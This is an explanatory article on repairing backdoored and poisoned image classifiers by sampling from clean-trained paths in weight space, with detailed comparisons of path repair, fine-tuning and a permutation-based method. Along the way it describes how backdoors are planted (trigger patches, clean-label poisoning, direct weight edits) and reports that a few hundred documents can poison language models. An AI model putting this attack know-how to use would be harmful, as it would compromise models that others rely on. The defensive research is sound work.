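# Repairing Backdoored and Poisoned Models by Sampling from Learned Paths in Weight Space

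## Backdoors, poisoned data and paths between trained networks

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works as expected. Attackers usually plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means corrupting part of a training set so that the trained model misbehaves. Someone who suspects a backdoor could train a new model, but training is expensive and trustworthy data may be scarce, so researchers have looked for ways to repair the suspect model instead. One family of repairs changes the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The defender treats the suspect network as one end of a path through the space of possible weights, trains the path on a small trusted dataset (the clean set), and deploys a network from somewhere along it.

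### A stop sign with a yellow square

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor in a network that sorts photographs of US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of stop-sign photographs, relabelled the copies "speed limit", and trained the network on the mixture. The backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. It classified 90.3% of the stop signs with yellow squares as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

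*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes backdoor poisoning from indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to raise the error on all inputs, and from targeted poisoning, which aims to cause errors on a few chosen test inputs and needs no trigger. An ordinary accuracy test reveals indiscriminate poisoning but not a backdoor.

The traffic-sign attack is vulnerable to inspection because its poisoned images are mislabeled. Anyone who browses the training set and finds a stop sign labeled "speed limit" will be suspicious. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested how easily a simple search finds such images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, ran it on a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned, and inspected by hand the images with the highest loss (those whose labels fitted worst). The first 300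 or so included about 20 of the poisoned images.

A clean-label attack evades this kind of inspection by altering training inputs while leaving their labels correct. (The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls attacks with false labels "dirty-label".) In the traffic example, the attacker would add yellow squares only to genuine speed-limit signs and hope that the network learned to associate the square with the label. A naive version of this attack works poorly, because a speed-limit sign is easy to recognise without the square, so learning to use the square does little to reduce training error. When Turner and colleagues tried the equivalent on photographs of animals and vehicles, attack success passed 50% for only one class, even at a poisoning rate of 25%.

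They solved this by making the poisoned images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One version used a generative model to blend each image slightly towards another class. The other added a small perturbation, computed to raise the loss of a separately trained classifier. The images still look correctly labelled to a person, but the trigger is now easier for the network to learn than the pictures' contents. Both versions produced working backdoors.

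### What the attacker controls

The yellow-square attack requires only write access to some training images, but many attackers have more access than that. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training samples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. The type of attack a defender faces depends largely on where the model came from. A company that gathers images from the web and trains its own network is exposed to data poisoning. If it instead outsources the whole job or fine-tunes a downloaded model (continues training it on new data), it may face model poisoning.

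Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who trains the model and may change the learning rate or even set the returned weights by hand. They tested a case in which a user downloads their backdoored US sign network and retrains its last layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The retrained network reached 74.9% accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, so part of the backdoor's effect had survived. The researchers then found groups of neurons in the US network that fired only when the trigger was present and multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20, an edit that an attacker who can only add pictures to the training set could not make. When they repeated the retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

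How much control an attacker has over the suspect model's weights matters a good deal for repairs that start from those weights. An attacker who only poisons data influences the weights indirectly, through a training run that someone else controls, while one who trains or releases the model can choose them with a particular repair in mind. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. NIST treats it as a case of the white-box setting, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system.

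The weaker attacker is still a realistic threat. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

### Two measures, one of them out of reach

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test inputs that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. Turner and colleagues define the second as a conditional probability:

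attack success rate = P( f(T(x)) = y* | y ≠ y* )

Here f is the classifier, x is an input with true label y, T is the operation that adds the trigger, and y* is the attacker's target label. The condition after the bar excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. A real speed-limit sign with a yellow square on it should still be classified as a speed-limit sign, so counting it would inflate the score.

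A defender with a clean set has examples of x and y, which are enough to measure clean accuracy. Measuring attack success also requires T and y*, which the defender doesn't know. The trigger could be a yellow square, a flower, a faint pattern spread over the whole image or something nobody has thought to look for. Clean accuracy is a poor substitute because a competent attacker barely changes it. In the traffic example, the clean and backdoored networks differed by 0.7 percentage points on this measure. With 1,000 test images, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about one point, so a gap that small would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise. A real user also has no clean version of the model for comparison. Gu and colleagues concluded that "validation testing alone is *not* sufficient" to detect their attack.

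Researchers who test repairs can report both numbers because they planted the backdoor themselves. Their attack success rates are useful evidence about a method, but if they use those rates to choose the repair's settings, they are relying on information that no real defender has.

### A curved path between two networks

A network's weights define a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Each point has a loss, which measures how badly the network with those weights does on some dataset, and training moves the point towards lower loss. Two training runs from different random starts end far apart, and the loss rises steeply along the straight line between them, so it was natural to think of the two solutions as isolated valleys.

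In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) showed that a gently curved path can join independently trained networks while the loss stays low throughout. Draxler and colleagues independently found the same. This is called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a trained, low-loss set of weights. For VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, on the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs, test error on the straight line between two independently trained networks rose to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. Along the curved path it stayed between 6.59% and 7.01%, no worse than the two networks at the ends. The curve was about one and a half times as long as the straight line.

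Their smooth path is a quadratic Bezier curve:

w(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) c + t² w₂, for t between 0 and 1

The endpoints w₁ and w₂ are the two trained networks. The control point c is a third full set of weights, and it bends the path towards itself without (in general) lying on it. Setting t = 0 gives the first network exactly and t = 1 gives the second. Training the path means finding a good c:

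1. Fix w₁ and w₂. They never change.
2. Start c at their average.
3. Draw t at random, uniformly between 0 and 1, and build the network w(t).
4. Compute the loss of w(t) on a batch of data.
5. Move c a little in the direction that lowers that loss, and return to step 3.

The average of the endpoints, m, is a convenient starting point for the control point c because it makes the initial path exactly the straight line. The path can be written as w(t) = (1 − t) w₁ + t w₂ + 2t(1 − t)(c − m), and the last term vanishes when c = m. Training changes only that term. The same factor, 2t(1 − t), scales the gradient that reaches c, so a draw at t = 0.5 has nearly three times as much influence on c as a draw at t = 0.1. Over many draws, the procedure lowers the average loss along the path. Garipov and colleagues report that an epoch of it usually takes less than 50% longer than an epoch of ordinary training.

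The three coefficients in the formula always add up to one, and it is worth working them out at a few positions:

| Position t | Share of w₁ | Share of c | Share of w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A model at t = 0.1 is still mostly the first endpoint. If that endpoint carries a backdoor, the "repaired" network has the backdoored weights at 81% strength plus a modest contribution from the control point, though behaviour does not change in proportion to these shares. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of one endpoint with those of a model further along the path, using a 164-layer network on the hundred-class CIFAR-100 images. Combining helps only if the two models make different mistakes. The benefit first appeared at about t = 0.1, and by t = 0.4 it matched the benefit of combining the two endpoints.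 So on ordinary images, a model at t = 0.1 has only begun to differ from its endpoint. The model could behave quite differently on triggered images. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), who first used the path as a repair, reported in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* that attack success fell from near 100% to near zero by t = 0.1.

The path between two networks is not unique. In two runs between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, using a path with a single sharp bend, the bends were 29.6 units apart, when the endpoints were only 50 apart. Two defenders with the same suspect model can therefore deploy rather different networks. Networks with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales internal signals using averages gathered in training, also need those averages recomputed for each model taken from the path. This takes an extra pass over data, for which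 a defender would have to use the clean set.

Most of the evidence for mode connectivity comes from small image classifiers, though Garipov and colleagues also joined two recurrent next-word models. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) have since connected pairs of independently trained image generators and pairs of independently trained small image-text models. They needed a different procedure, which shifts a few layers at a time and retrains after each shift.

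Some networks can be connected by a straight path along which the loss stays low, and these networks are said to share a loss basin. Networks that share the early part of their training are usually in the same basin. Independently trained networks usually aren't, though *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that low-loss straight paths often emerge between them after accounting for symmetries such as neuron permutation, the reordering of a network's internal units.

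### Regions whose corners are trained too

A Bezier path has one trainable point between two fixed ones. In *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021) made all of the points trainable. In the simplest case, they start with the straight line between two randomly initialized networks. For each batch of data, they pick a random position α on the line, compute the loss of the network there, and update both ends, scaling the gradient by 1 − α for one end and α for the other. This moves the whole line through weight space until every network on it performs well. A penalty on the squared cosine of the angle between the ends keeps them close to perpendicular, as independently trained networks are, so that the networks on the line don't become near-copies of one another.

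The same loop can train Bezier curves with movable ends and simplexes, which generalise the line to a triangle, a tetrahedron and so on. A point in a simplex is a weighted average of its corners, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The loop needs only one training run, whereas the 2018 method first trains two networks and then the path between them.

In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) keep already trained networks as fixed corners of a region in weight space. They add new corners one at a time, training each to keep the average loss at five randomly sampled points low and the region's volume large. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, they could add ten connecting corners between two trained networks before the volume collapsed, so the low-loss region there has at least ten dimensions. All 25 models they sampled from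 each such region scored above 98% on the training data. A variant grows the region from a single trained network, which suits a defender who has one suspect model. The method of Wortsman and colleagues starts from random weights, so it has no obvious place for that model.

The term "weight-space ensemble" refers to any such path or region from which someone draws models. "Ensemble" also has an older meaning, a vote among separate networks, so three operations must be distinguished to avoid confusion.

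Sampling means choosing one position on the path, say t = 0.4, and deploying only the network built there, which takes as much compute to run as one ordinary network. Weight averaging also gives a single network, but the user takes the mean of several models' weights without searching for a good path. Wortsman and colleagues point out that averaging independently trained networks gives accuracy no better than an untrained network's. Averaging can work very well when the networks share a basin, and the midpoint of the regions Wortsman and colleagues trained often beat a normally trained network. The midpoint of a Bezier path differs from a plain average of its ends because the trained control point contributes half of it.

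Averaging predictions leaves the networks' weights unchanged. Each network processes the input, and the user averages their outputs. This also works for independently trained networks, but the computation required grows with the number of networks. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of 50 networks spaced along a path and got a test error of 21.03%, compared with 22.0% for the two endpoints alone. As a defence, averaging fails if every network has the same backdoor and ranks the attacker's label first, because the average will then rank it first too.

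### What clean training leaves undecided

In path repair, training on clean data can keep clean loss low along the path while the weights move away from the configuration that supports the backdoor. The path contains many networks that do the ordinary task about equally well, and the defender hopes that some of them lack the backdoor. Path repair follows the procedure above, except that the batches in step 4 come from the clean set.

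Training the path lowers the average loss of w(t) on clean inputs and uses no triggered inputs. A control point that removes the backdoor therefore gives the same training loss as one that preserves it, provided that they do equally well on clean data. The defender cannot simply add a term for triggered inputs. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* that directly raising the loss on poisoned samples is difficult for someone who receives a finished model, because the attack is unknown and its trigger may be hard to recover.

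Networks in the same low-loss region can behave differently on unusual inputs, even when they perform similarly on clean data. Wortsman and colleagues trained a line of networks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found that models with similar accuracy on clean images differed in accuracy on images with artificial snow or altered contrast. This variation is encouraging for repair, but it gives no reason to expect the networks to differ in their response to the attacker's trigger.

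A backdoor in the suspect model must keep working along the first part of the path, because the network at t = 0 is the suspect model itself and its outputs change gradually as the weights do. How far the backdoor keeps working can only be found by experiment, and the defender has no triggered images to test with.

Sometimes the backdoor persists along the entire path. Peng and colleagues took an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 images, 5% of them poisoned with an invisible trigger, and used clean data to train a Bezier path from it to a slightly fine-tuned copy in the same loss basin. The loss on poisoned samples, measured against the attacker's label, stayed low along the path, so the networks on it still responded to the trigger.

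## Joining two backdoored image classifiers

Zhao and colleagues introduced path repair at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020. They joined two networks that had the same backdoor, so the repair could work only if the curve between them passed through networks without the backdoor.

### The networks, the trigger and the clean set

The main experiments used a 16-layer VGG and a 26-layer ResNet, a design in which signals can skip layers. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits. To plant the backdoor, Zhao and colleagues followed the *BadNets* method. They picked 10% of the training images at random, put a white block near the bottom right corner of each, and changed the labels. They then trained two networks on the same poisoned data.

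The attacks changed the labels in one of two ways. In the single-target attack, every triggered image gets the same false label, class 1. In the all-targets attack, the false label is the true label plus one, with the last class wrapping round to the first. This backdoor is harder to plant because the network must still recognise the object to give the intended wrong answer. With VGG on CIFAR-10, the all-targets attack succeeded on about 87% of triggered images, compared with at least 98% for the single-target attack. The two single-target networks classified 85% and 87% of clean images correctly, close to the 88% of an untampered network.

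The clean set contained between 50 and 2,500 images. Zhao and colleagues took them from the datasets' test images and measured the results on 5,000 other test images. Their defender therefore had correctly labelled images from the same source as the training data, and neither suspect network had seen them. A real defender may have only images that match the task less well.

Zhao and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could not tamper with the clean set, which stays private to the user. Chen, Das and colleagues (2021) suggest in a patent application for the method, *Mitigating Adversarial Effects in Machine Learning Systems*, that users collect and label the clean images themselves or get them from a trusted source. In the main experiments, the attacker only poisons the training data, but Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who prepared the endpoints in anticipation of path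 repair.

The defender needs two networks with the same architecture. If they have the poisoned dataset, they can train a second network on it, which takes another full training run. If they have only a single downloaded model, they must make the second network from that model.

### How the path compared with fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues trained each path for 100 epochs on the clean set. With VGG on CIFAR-10, most of the networks between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 resisted the trigger, under both the single-target and the all-targets attack. They also labeled triggered images correctly about as often as clean ones, except near the ends of the path. Accuracy on triggered images matters because an attack can also fail when a damaged network gives the image some other wrong label. Paths between backdoored networks for CIFAR-100 removed the backdoor too.

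A defender with clean images has simpler options than sampling from a path, and the strongest is fine-tuning the suspect network on those images. The table compares how well the two repairs work against the single-target attack. The path results use the model at t = 0.1 for VGG on CIFAR-10, t = 0.2 for both ResNets, and t = 0.7 for VGG on SVHN.

| Data and network | Clean images | Path: clean accuracy | Path: attack success | Fine-tuning: clean accuracy | Fine-tuning: attack success |
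|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 2,500 | 88% | 1.1% | 84% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 250 | 77% | 3.3% | 74% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 50 | 63% | 2.5% | 46% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 2,500 | 87% | 0.6% | 85% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 250 | 77% | 2.3% | 83% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 50 | 67% | 5.3% | 72% | 18% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 2,500 | 96% | 2.5% | 96% | 14% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 250 | 89% | 4.3% | 89% | 63% |
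| SVHN, ResNet | 50 | 82% | 16% | 76% | 60% |
| SVHN, VGG | 2,500 | 95% | 2% | 93% | 11% |
| SVHN, VGG | 250 | 87% | 9% | 89% | 30% |
| SVHN, VGG | 50 | 75% | 22% | 77% | 61% |

With VGG on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed the backdoor about as well as the path did, but the path kept more clean accuracy, by 4 points with 2,500 images and 17 points with 50. With ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 images or fewer, fine-tuning kept more clean accuracy than the path but removed the backdoor less well, leaving attack success between 8.7% and 20%.

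The SVHN ResNet with 250 clean images best shows why a defender can't choose between the two repairs on clean accuracy alone. Both gave 89% clean accuracy, but attack success was 4.3% on the path and 63% after fine-tuning.

The lowest attack success rates in the table are probably close to the lowest possible. Zhao and colleagues also trained new VGG networks from scratch on the clean CIFAR-10 images alone. Although their training data never included the trigger, these networks assigned between 0.3% and 3.2% of triggered images to the attacker's class, presumably through ordinary mistakes. The path's rates for the same architecture and data were 0.8% to 3.3%. Training from scratch was not a practical repair, though, because it gave only 50% clean accuracy even with 2,500 images.

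Fine-tuning might do better with other settings, and Zhao and colleagues tested some of them for VGG on CIFAR-10. A high learning rate of 0.05 removed the backdoor faster but could greatly reduce clean accuracy. At 0.01, with 1,000 images, fine-tuning kept more clean accuracy than the path but left attack success at about 40%. They concluded that a defender who cannot measure attack success would struggle to choose the settings. That is fair, but the path also has a setting to choose, the position t. The best position differed between experiments, and the researchers, unlike a defender, could measure attack success at each position.

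Because training can find many different paths between the same endpoints, a single good result might be luck. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained ten paths for each size of clean set, using ResNet on CIFAR-10 and varying the learning rate and the starting control point. With 2,500 images, the networks at t = 0.2 averaged 87% clean accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.21 points, and 1.2% attack success with a standard deviation of 0.47 points, so the choice of path mattered little here. These runs don't show how much the results would vary between pairs of suspect networks.

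All of these backdoors used a white block as the trigger, and the type of trigger can greatly affect how well a repair works. *TARE* (2026), a study of how much backdoor repairs reduce clean accuracy, tested fine-tuning against a "blended" attack, in which the trigger is a second image mixed faintly into the first. After fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded 87.5% of the time on average across eight training seeds.

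### Choosing a position without seeing the trigger

Zhao and colleagues recommend that a defender who can't measure the attack success rate choose t by clean accuracy. The defender deploys a network from the path whose accuracy is about 6 percentage points below the suspect endpoint's accuracy on a full clean test set.

A defender who has only the small clean set can estimate accuracy by cross-validation. The defender splits the set into five groups, trains the path on four, measures accuracy on the fifth, and repeats until each group has been the test group. The estimates are less stable because each test group is small, so Zhao and colleagues suggest a larger allowance of 10 points.

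Chen and colleagues describe a similar rule in the patent application, which is to set a minimum acceptable accuracy and take the point furthest from the suspect network that still meets it. They also suggest building paths between networks with known triggers, recording how attack success changes with t, and using the averages to predict attack success on a new path. This works only if the unknown backdoor fades at about the same rate as the known ones.

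These rules rely on attack success falling much faster than clean accuracy as t moves away from an endpoint. A modest loss of clean accuracy then indicates that the network is far enough from the endpoint for the backdoor to be gone. Zhao and colleagues chose 6 points from plots of their own experiments, which included the attack results, so the number fits the attacks they had already tried.

Can the rule tell a repaired network from an unrepaired one? Their results suggest that it can't, because clean accuracy and the backdoor can change independently:

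- With VGG on CIFAR-10 and 2,500 clean images, the network at t = 0.1 had lost the backdoor and scored 88% on clean images, 3 points *above* the endpoint at t = 0. The repair had come without any drop in accuracy.
- In the ten-run experiment with 2,500 images, moving from t = 0.2 to t = 0.4 cost 6.5 points of clean accuracy. Attack success was already 1.2% and fell only to 0.8%, so almost all of that cost bought nothing.
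- Paths between two *untampered* VGG networks lost up to 5 points with 2,500 clean images and up to 10 points with 1,000. There was no backdoor to remove.
- Zhao and colleagues also pruned about 60% of a backdoored VGG network's parameters and retrained it on 2,500 clean images. It reached 88% clean accuracy, the same as the path, with an attack success rate of 43%.

The pruned network did not come from a path, so it tests clean accuracy as a sign of repair more than it tests the rule itself. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), which proposes a rival repair, tests the rule more directly. It ran the published path-repair code on CIFAR-10 networks with 5% of the clean training data, joining each backdoored network to a fine-tuned copy of itself. A defender would have seen similar drops in clean accuracy for two different triggers, 5.1 points for a small checkerboard and 4.4 points for a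 random pattern blended into the whole image. Attack success fell from 100% to 6% for the checkerboard but was still 70.65% for the blended pattern.

*TARE* adds a control that makes such drops easier to interpret. It repairs both a backdoored network and a twin, trained in the same way but without a working backdoor, and compares how much accuracy each loses. The twin's drop in accuracy is due to the procedure alone. This helps researchers comparing repairs, but a defender who downloads a model without knowing how it was trained has no such twin.

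The 6-point rule has another problem when clean images are scarce. In the VGG experiment on CIFAR-10, the endpoint at t = 0 had 85% clean accuracy, so the rule allows accuracy as low as 79%. With 250 clean images, accuracy had fallen to 77% by t = 0.1. To stay at or above 79%, the defender would probably have to choose a network even closer to the backdoored endpoint, where the backdoor is more likely to survive.

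With 50 images, the network at t = 0.1 had an attack success rate of only 2.5%, but its accuracy was 63%. That is 22 points below the endpoint, too large a drop for either the 6-point or the 10-point allowance. Zhao and colleagues advise using more than 50 images for cross-validation because the results with 50 differed so much from the others.

### Evidence on why the backdoor disappears

To explain the repair, Zhao and colleagues first tested whether any large change to the weights would have worked. They made 1,000 copies of one backdoored network and added random Gaussian noise to each copy's weights. The noise in each weight had a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two endpoints' values for that weight. The copies had low clean accuracy and high attack success, and the researchers concluded that random changes are unlikely to produce a good repair.

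This is a useful check, but the noisy networks are a poor match for the networks on the path. Noise of that size moves a network by about the distance between the two endpoints. A network at t = 0.1 has moved only about a fifth of that distance, assuming a symmetrical Bezier curve one and a half times as long as the straight line between its ends. So the experiment rules out large random changes as a repair but does not test smaller ones.

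The high attack success rates are also hard to interpret. In a related test with VGG on CIFAR-10, noisy versions of one endpoint averaged 21% clean accuracy and 97% attack success. A broken network that gave every image the target label, with or without the trigger, would score 100% on attack success. The noisy networks may have been partly broken in this way. If so, their attack success rates are weak evidence about whether the trigger itself still had an effect.

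The other analysis compared input gradients. An input gradient describes how a network's loss on an image would change if each pixel changed slightly, so it gives some indication of which parts of the image affect the loss. For each image, Zhao and colleagues took the gradient from a network on the path and the gradient from an endpoint, and computed

m = |s − 1| / 2

where s is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. The distance m is 0 when the gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Away from the endpoints, the gradients differed more on triggered images than on clean ones. The researchers took this as a sign that the path neutralises the backdoor while preserving ordinary behaviour.

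The result is consistent with the attack success rates, but it mostly reflects the same change, since a network that has stopped responding to the white block should also have different gradients on images that contain it. The comparison does not identify the weights that supported the backdoor or explain why training on clean images moved the path away from them. It also requires triggered images, which a defender lacks.

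There are at least two possible explanations for why the path removes the backdoor. Training on clean images may overwrite it, as in fine-tuning. Or two separately trained networks may implement the backdoor with different internal features, so that mixing their weights disrupts both versions, while the control point is trained to preserve accuracy on the ordinary task. The success of fine-tuning with VGG on CIFAR-10 favours the first explanation. The second better fits the cases where the path removed the backdoor and fine-tuning did not, but the experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

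### Unequal endpoints and a single suspect network

In the main experiments, both endpoints were trained on the same poisoned dataset. Zhao and colleagues also joined a network with 30% of its training data poisoned to one with 10% poisoned. The path again removed the backdoor quickly, so the endpoints did not need to be equally poisoned.

A defender with only one suspect network can fine-tune a copy of it and use the copy as the other endpoint. Zhao and colleagues tried this with VGG on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images for 100 epochs. On a path trained with 250 images, the attack failed on every triggered image by t = 0.25.

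This result is weaker than it sounds because the trigger had already stopped working in the fine-tuned endpoint. That endpoint also had higher clean accuracy than the network at t = 0.25, so the defender would have done better to deploy the endpoint itself. The variant would be useful if it removed backdoors that fine-tuning leaves behind, but it often did poorly in later tests. Peng and colleagues found that one blended trigger still succeeded 99% of the time.

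### Errors written into the weights

Zhao and colleagues also tried to repair networks whose weights an attacker had edited directly. Such an attacker might flip bits where a deployed system stores its weights, using a laser or a technique called row hammer, which disturbs computer memory. The attacker wants the network to misclassify a few chosen images, without any trigger, while classifying other images as before.

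The researchers began with two untampered VGG networks for CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 88% and 86%. They chose 1,000 test images and edited each network's weights so that it gave randomly selected wrong labels to four of them while keeping its answers on the other 996. Both networks then mislabeled all four images as intended. Accuracy on other images fell to 78% and 75%, so a defender who knew roughly how accurate the networks should be would have noticed the edits.

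At t = 0.1, the path removed all four errors for every combination of architecture and dataset and every size of clean set, from 50 to 2,500 images. For VGG on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy ranged from 88% with 50 images to 92% with 2,500. Fine-tuning also removed all four errors in that case, with clean accuracy between 82% and 88%. In several of the other experiments, fine-tuning left one of the four errors, an attack success rate of 25%.

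These errors seem more fragile than backdoors. Adding random noise to the weights of the edited VGG networks cut attack success to 36% for one endpoint and 19% for the other, while the same noise left attack success at 97% and 91% in the backdoored networks. Zhao and colleagues describe error injection as the easier attack to counter. Their perfect score is good evidence that the repair works against this particular attack, but with only four target images per experiment, it gives little basis for estimating how often the repair would fail.

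### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, with the change computed to make a trained network answer wrongly. The attacker does not need to poison the training data or alter the weights. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether averaging the predictions of networks from a path could help against adversarial examples.

The researchers joined two untampered VGG networks for CIFAR-10 with a path trained on the full training set. The attacker computed perturbations against one of the endpoints and knew nothing about the path. The defender picked networks at random positions along the path and averaged their outputs. Attack success fell only from 85% to 79%, even though the attacker was at such a disadvantage. The researchers think this is probably because a perturbation that fools one network often fools similar ones, so most of the averaged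 networks make the same mistake.

They also trained two networks to resist small perturbations by showing them perturbed images with the correct labels, which is called adversarial training. They then joined the two networks using ordinary images. The networks along the path did about as well as the endpoints on clean data but were more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Training on clean images doesn't determine how a network responds to perturbed images, just as it doesn't determine how it responds to triggered ones.

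The researchers trained paths on adversarial examples by keeping the usual procedure but perturbing the images to raise each sampled network's loss. This removed the rise in vulnerability along paths between two adversarially trained networks and between two ordinary ones, but not between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. Averaging predictions along these paths still gave little protection.

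*Bridging Models to Defend* (2023) extended the approach to several kinds of perturbation at once. An ordinary path between two networks, each trained against a different kind, did not stay robust to both, so the method generates perturbations of both kinds while training the path. A defender can do this because harmful perturbations can be computed from the network's own gradients.

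## Repairing one suspect model with a rearranged copy of itself

A defender usually has only one suspect model. Zhao and colleagues suggested using a fine-tuned copy as the second endpoint, but the copy may be so close to the original that every network on the path between them still has the backdoor. At ICML 2025, Peng and colleagues presented a way to create the second endpoint by reordering the suspect network's neurons.

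### Why a path to a fine-tuned copy can keep the backdoor

A backdoored network already classifies clean images well, so its loss and gradients on them are small, and fine-tuning on them changes the weights very little. *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023) checked this on an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger in 10% of the images. After fine-tuning on clean images (5% of the training set), the size of each neuron's weights had barely changed and the backdoor still worked.

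This has a direct consequence for the path. Suppose that fine-tuning moves the weights from w₁ to w₁ + δ. The Bezier curve between the two networks is then

w(t) = w₁ + tδ + 2t(1 − t)(c − m)

where c is the control point and m is the average of the endpoints. The shift δ is small because fine-tuning did little. The bend c − m also tends to stay small, because c starts at m and the straight line already has low clean loss, so training has little reason to move it. Every network on the path is the suspect network plus a small change.

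*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar problem outside security. Fine-tuning could fail to stop a network from relying on spurious attributes, which are features that go along with the right answer in the training data but aren't the reason for it. A backdoor trigger is much like a spurious attribute planted on purpose.

Peng and colleagues tested the one-model variant of path connection against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, using the same type of 18-layer network (PreAct-ResNet18). The defender had 2,500 clean images (5% of the training set), trained the path for 200 epochs, and deployed the network at t = 0.4. The results depended heavily on the trigger. For the BadNet attack, which put a white square in 5% of the training images, attack success fell from 88.74% to 7.62%. For the Blended attack, which mixed a faint Hello Kitty picture into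 5% of the images, it fell only from 99.61% to 99.01%.

Clean accuracy fell by similar amounts in both tests, 0.47 points for BadNet and 0.43 points for Blended, so the difference was not visible from that measure.

The twelve attacks were each tested at three poisoning rates. In 35 of these 36 tests, the attack succeeded on more than 15% of triggered images before repair. Path connection brought the success rate below 15% in only five of those 35 tests, four of them at a poisoning rate of 10%. The results also depended on the type of network. After path connection, an attack called LF, which designs its trigger by analysing image frequencies, still succeeded 97% of the time on the 18-layer network but only 1% of the time on a 19-layer VGG. BadNet was harder to remove from the VGG, where it still succeeded 55% of the time.

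These tests used the one-model variant, so they don't contradict the better results that Zhao and colleagues got by joining two separately trained networks, whose weights are much further apart.

### Same network, different order

Two neurons in a hidden layer can swap places, taking their incoming and outgoing weights with them, without changing the function the network computes. This property is called permutation symmetry. In a convolutional network, the same is true of channels, each of which applies one filter across the whole image.

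In matrix form, let W_l be the weights of layer l and P_l a permutation matrix, which reorders that layer's neurons. The reordered network has the weights

W_l → P_l W_l P_{l−1}ᵀ

The factor P_{l−1}ᵀ undoes the reordering of the previous layer. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the order of the neurons doesn't affect how it acts, and the permutations cancel out by the time the signal reaches the output.

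The reordered network is still at a different point in weight space. A straight line from the original to the reordered copy mixes each neuron with an unrelated one, and the networks in the middle usually work badly.

Researchers have mostly used permutations to align independently trained networks, which may have learned similar features in a different order. Neuron alignment reorders one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, and the two networks then often share a loss basin. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a simple version of this for networks without nonlinear activations, where reordering connects some perfect solutions that previously had no zero-loss path between them. Peng and colleagues instead reorder a copy of the suspect model to move it out of the suspect's basin.

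To find a suitable order, they run the clean images through the suspect network and record the activations x of each layer. They then look for the permutation P that makes the sum of ‖x − Px‖² over the images as large as possible. Reordering a vector doesn't change its length, so

‖x − Px‖² = 2‖x‖² − 2 x·Px

and the distance is largest when x·Px is smallest. In other words, the method pairs each neuron with one that tends to respond to different images. The actual code uses correlations between normalised activations, and a standard method for assignment problems, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best pairing without trying every order.

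### Two curves per round

Peng and colleagues call their repair Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity, or TSC. One round goes as follows:

1. Copy the suspect network and reorder the copy's neurons to be as badly matched to the original as possible. The copy behaves identically, backdoor included.
2. Train a Bezier curve from the original to the copy, using only clean images.
3. Take the network at t = 0.4 on this curve. It has a higher loss on triggered images, but also on clean ones.
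4. Reorder that network's neurons to match the original as *well* as possible. This changes its position but not its behaviour.
5. Train another curve on clean images, from the original to the realigned network.
6. Take the network at t = 0.4 on this second curve and fine-tune it for five epochs at a very low learning rate.

The result becomes the suspect network for the next round. For ordinary classifiers, Peng and colleagues recommend three rounds, because one was not enough for some attacks. Backdoors with low poisoning rates tended to need more rounds. At a rate of 10%, one or two rounds could remove some backdoors, while at 1%, removing all of them took three.

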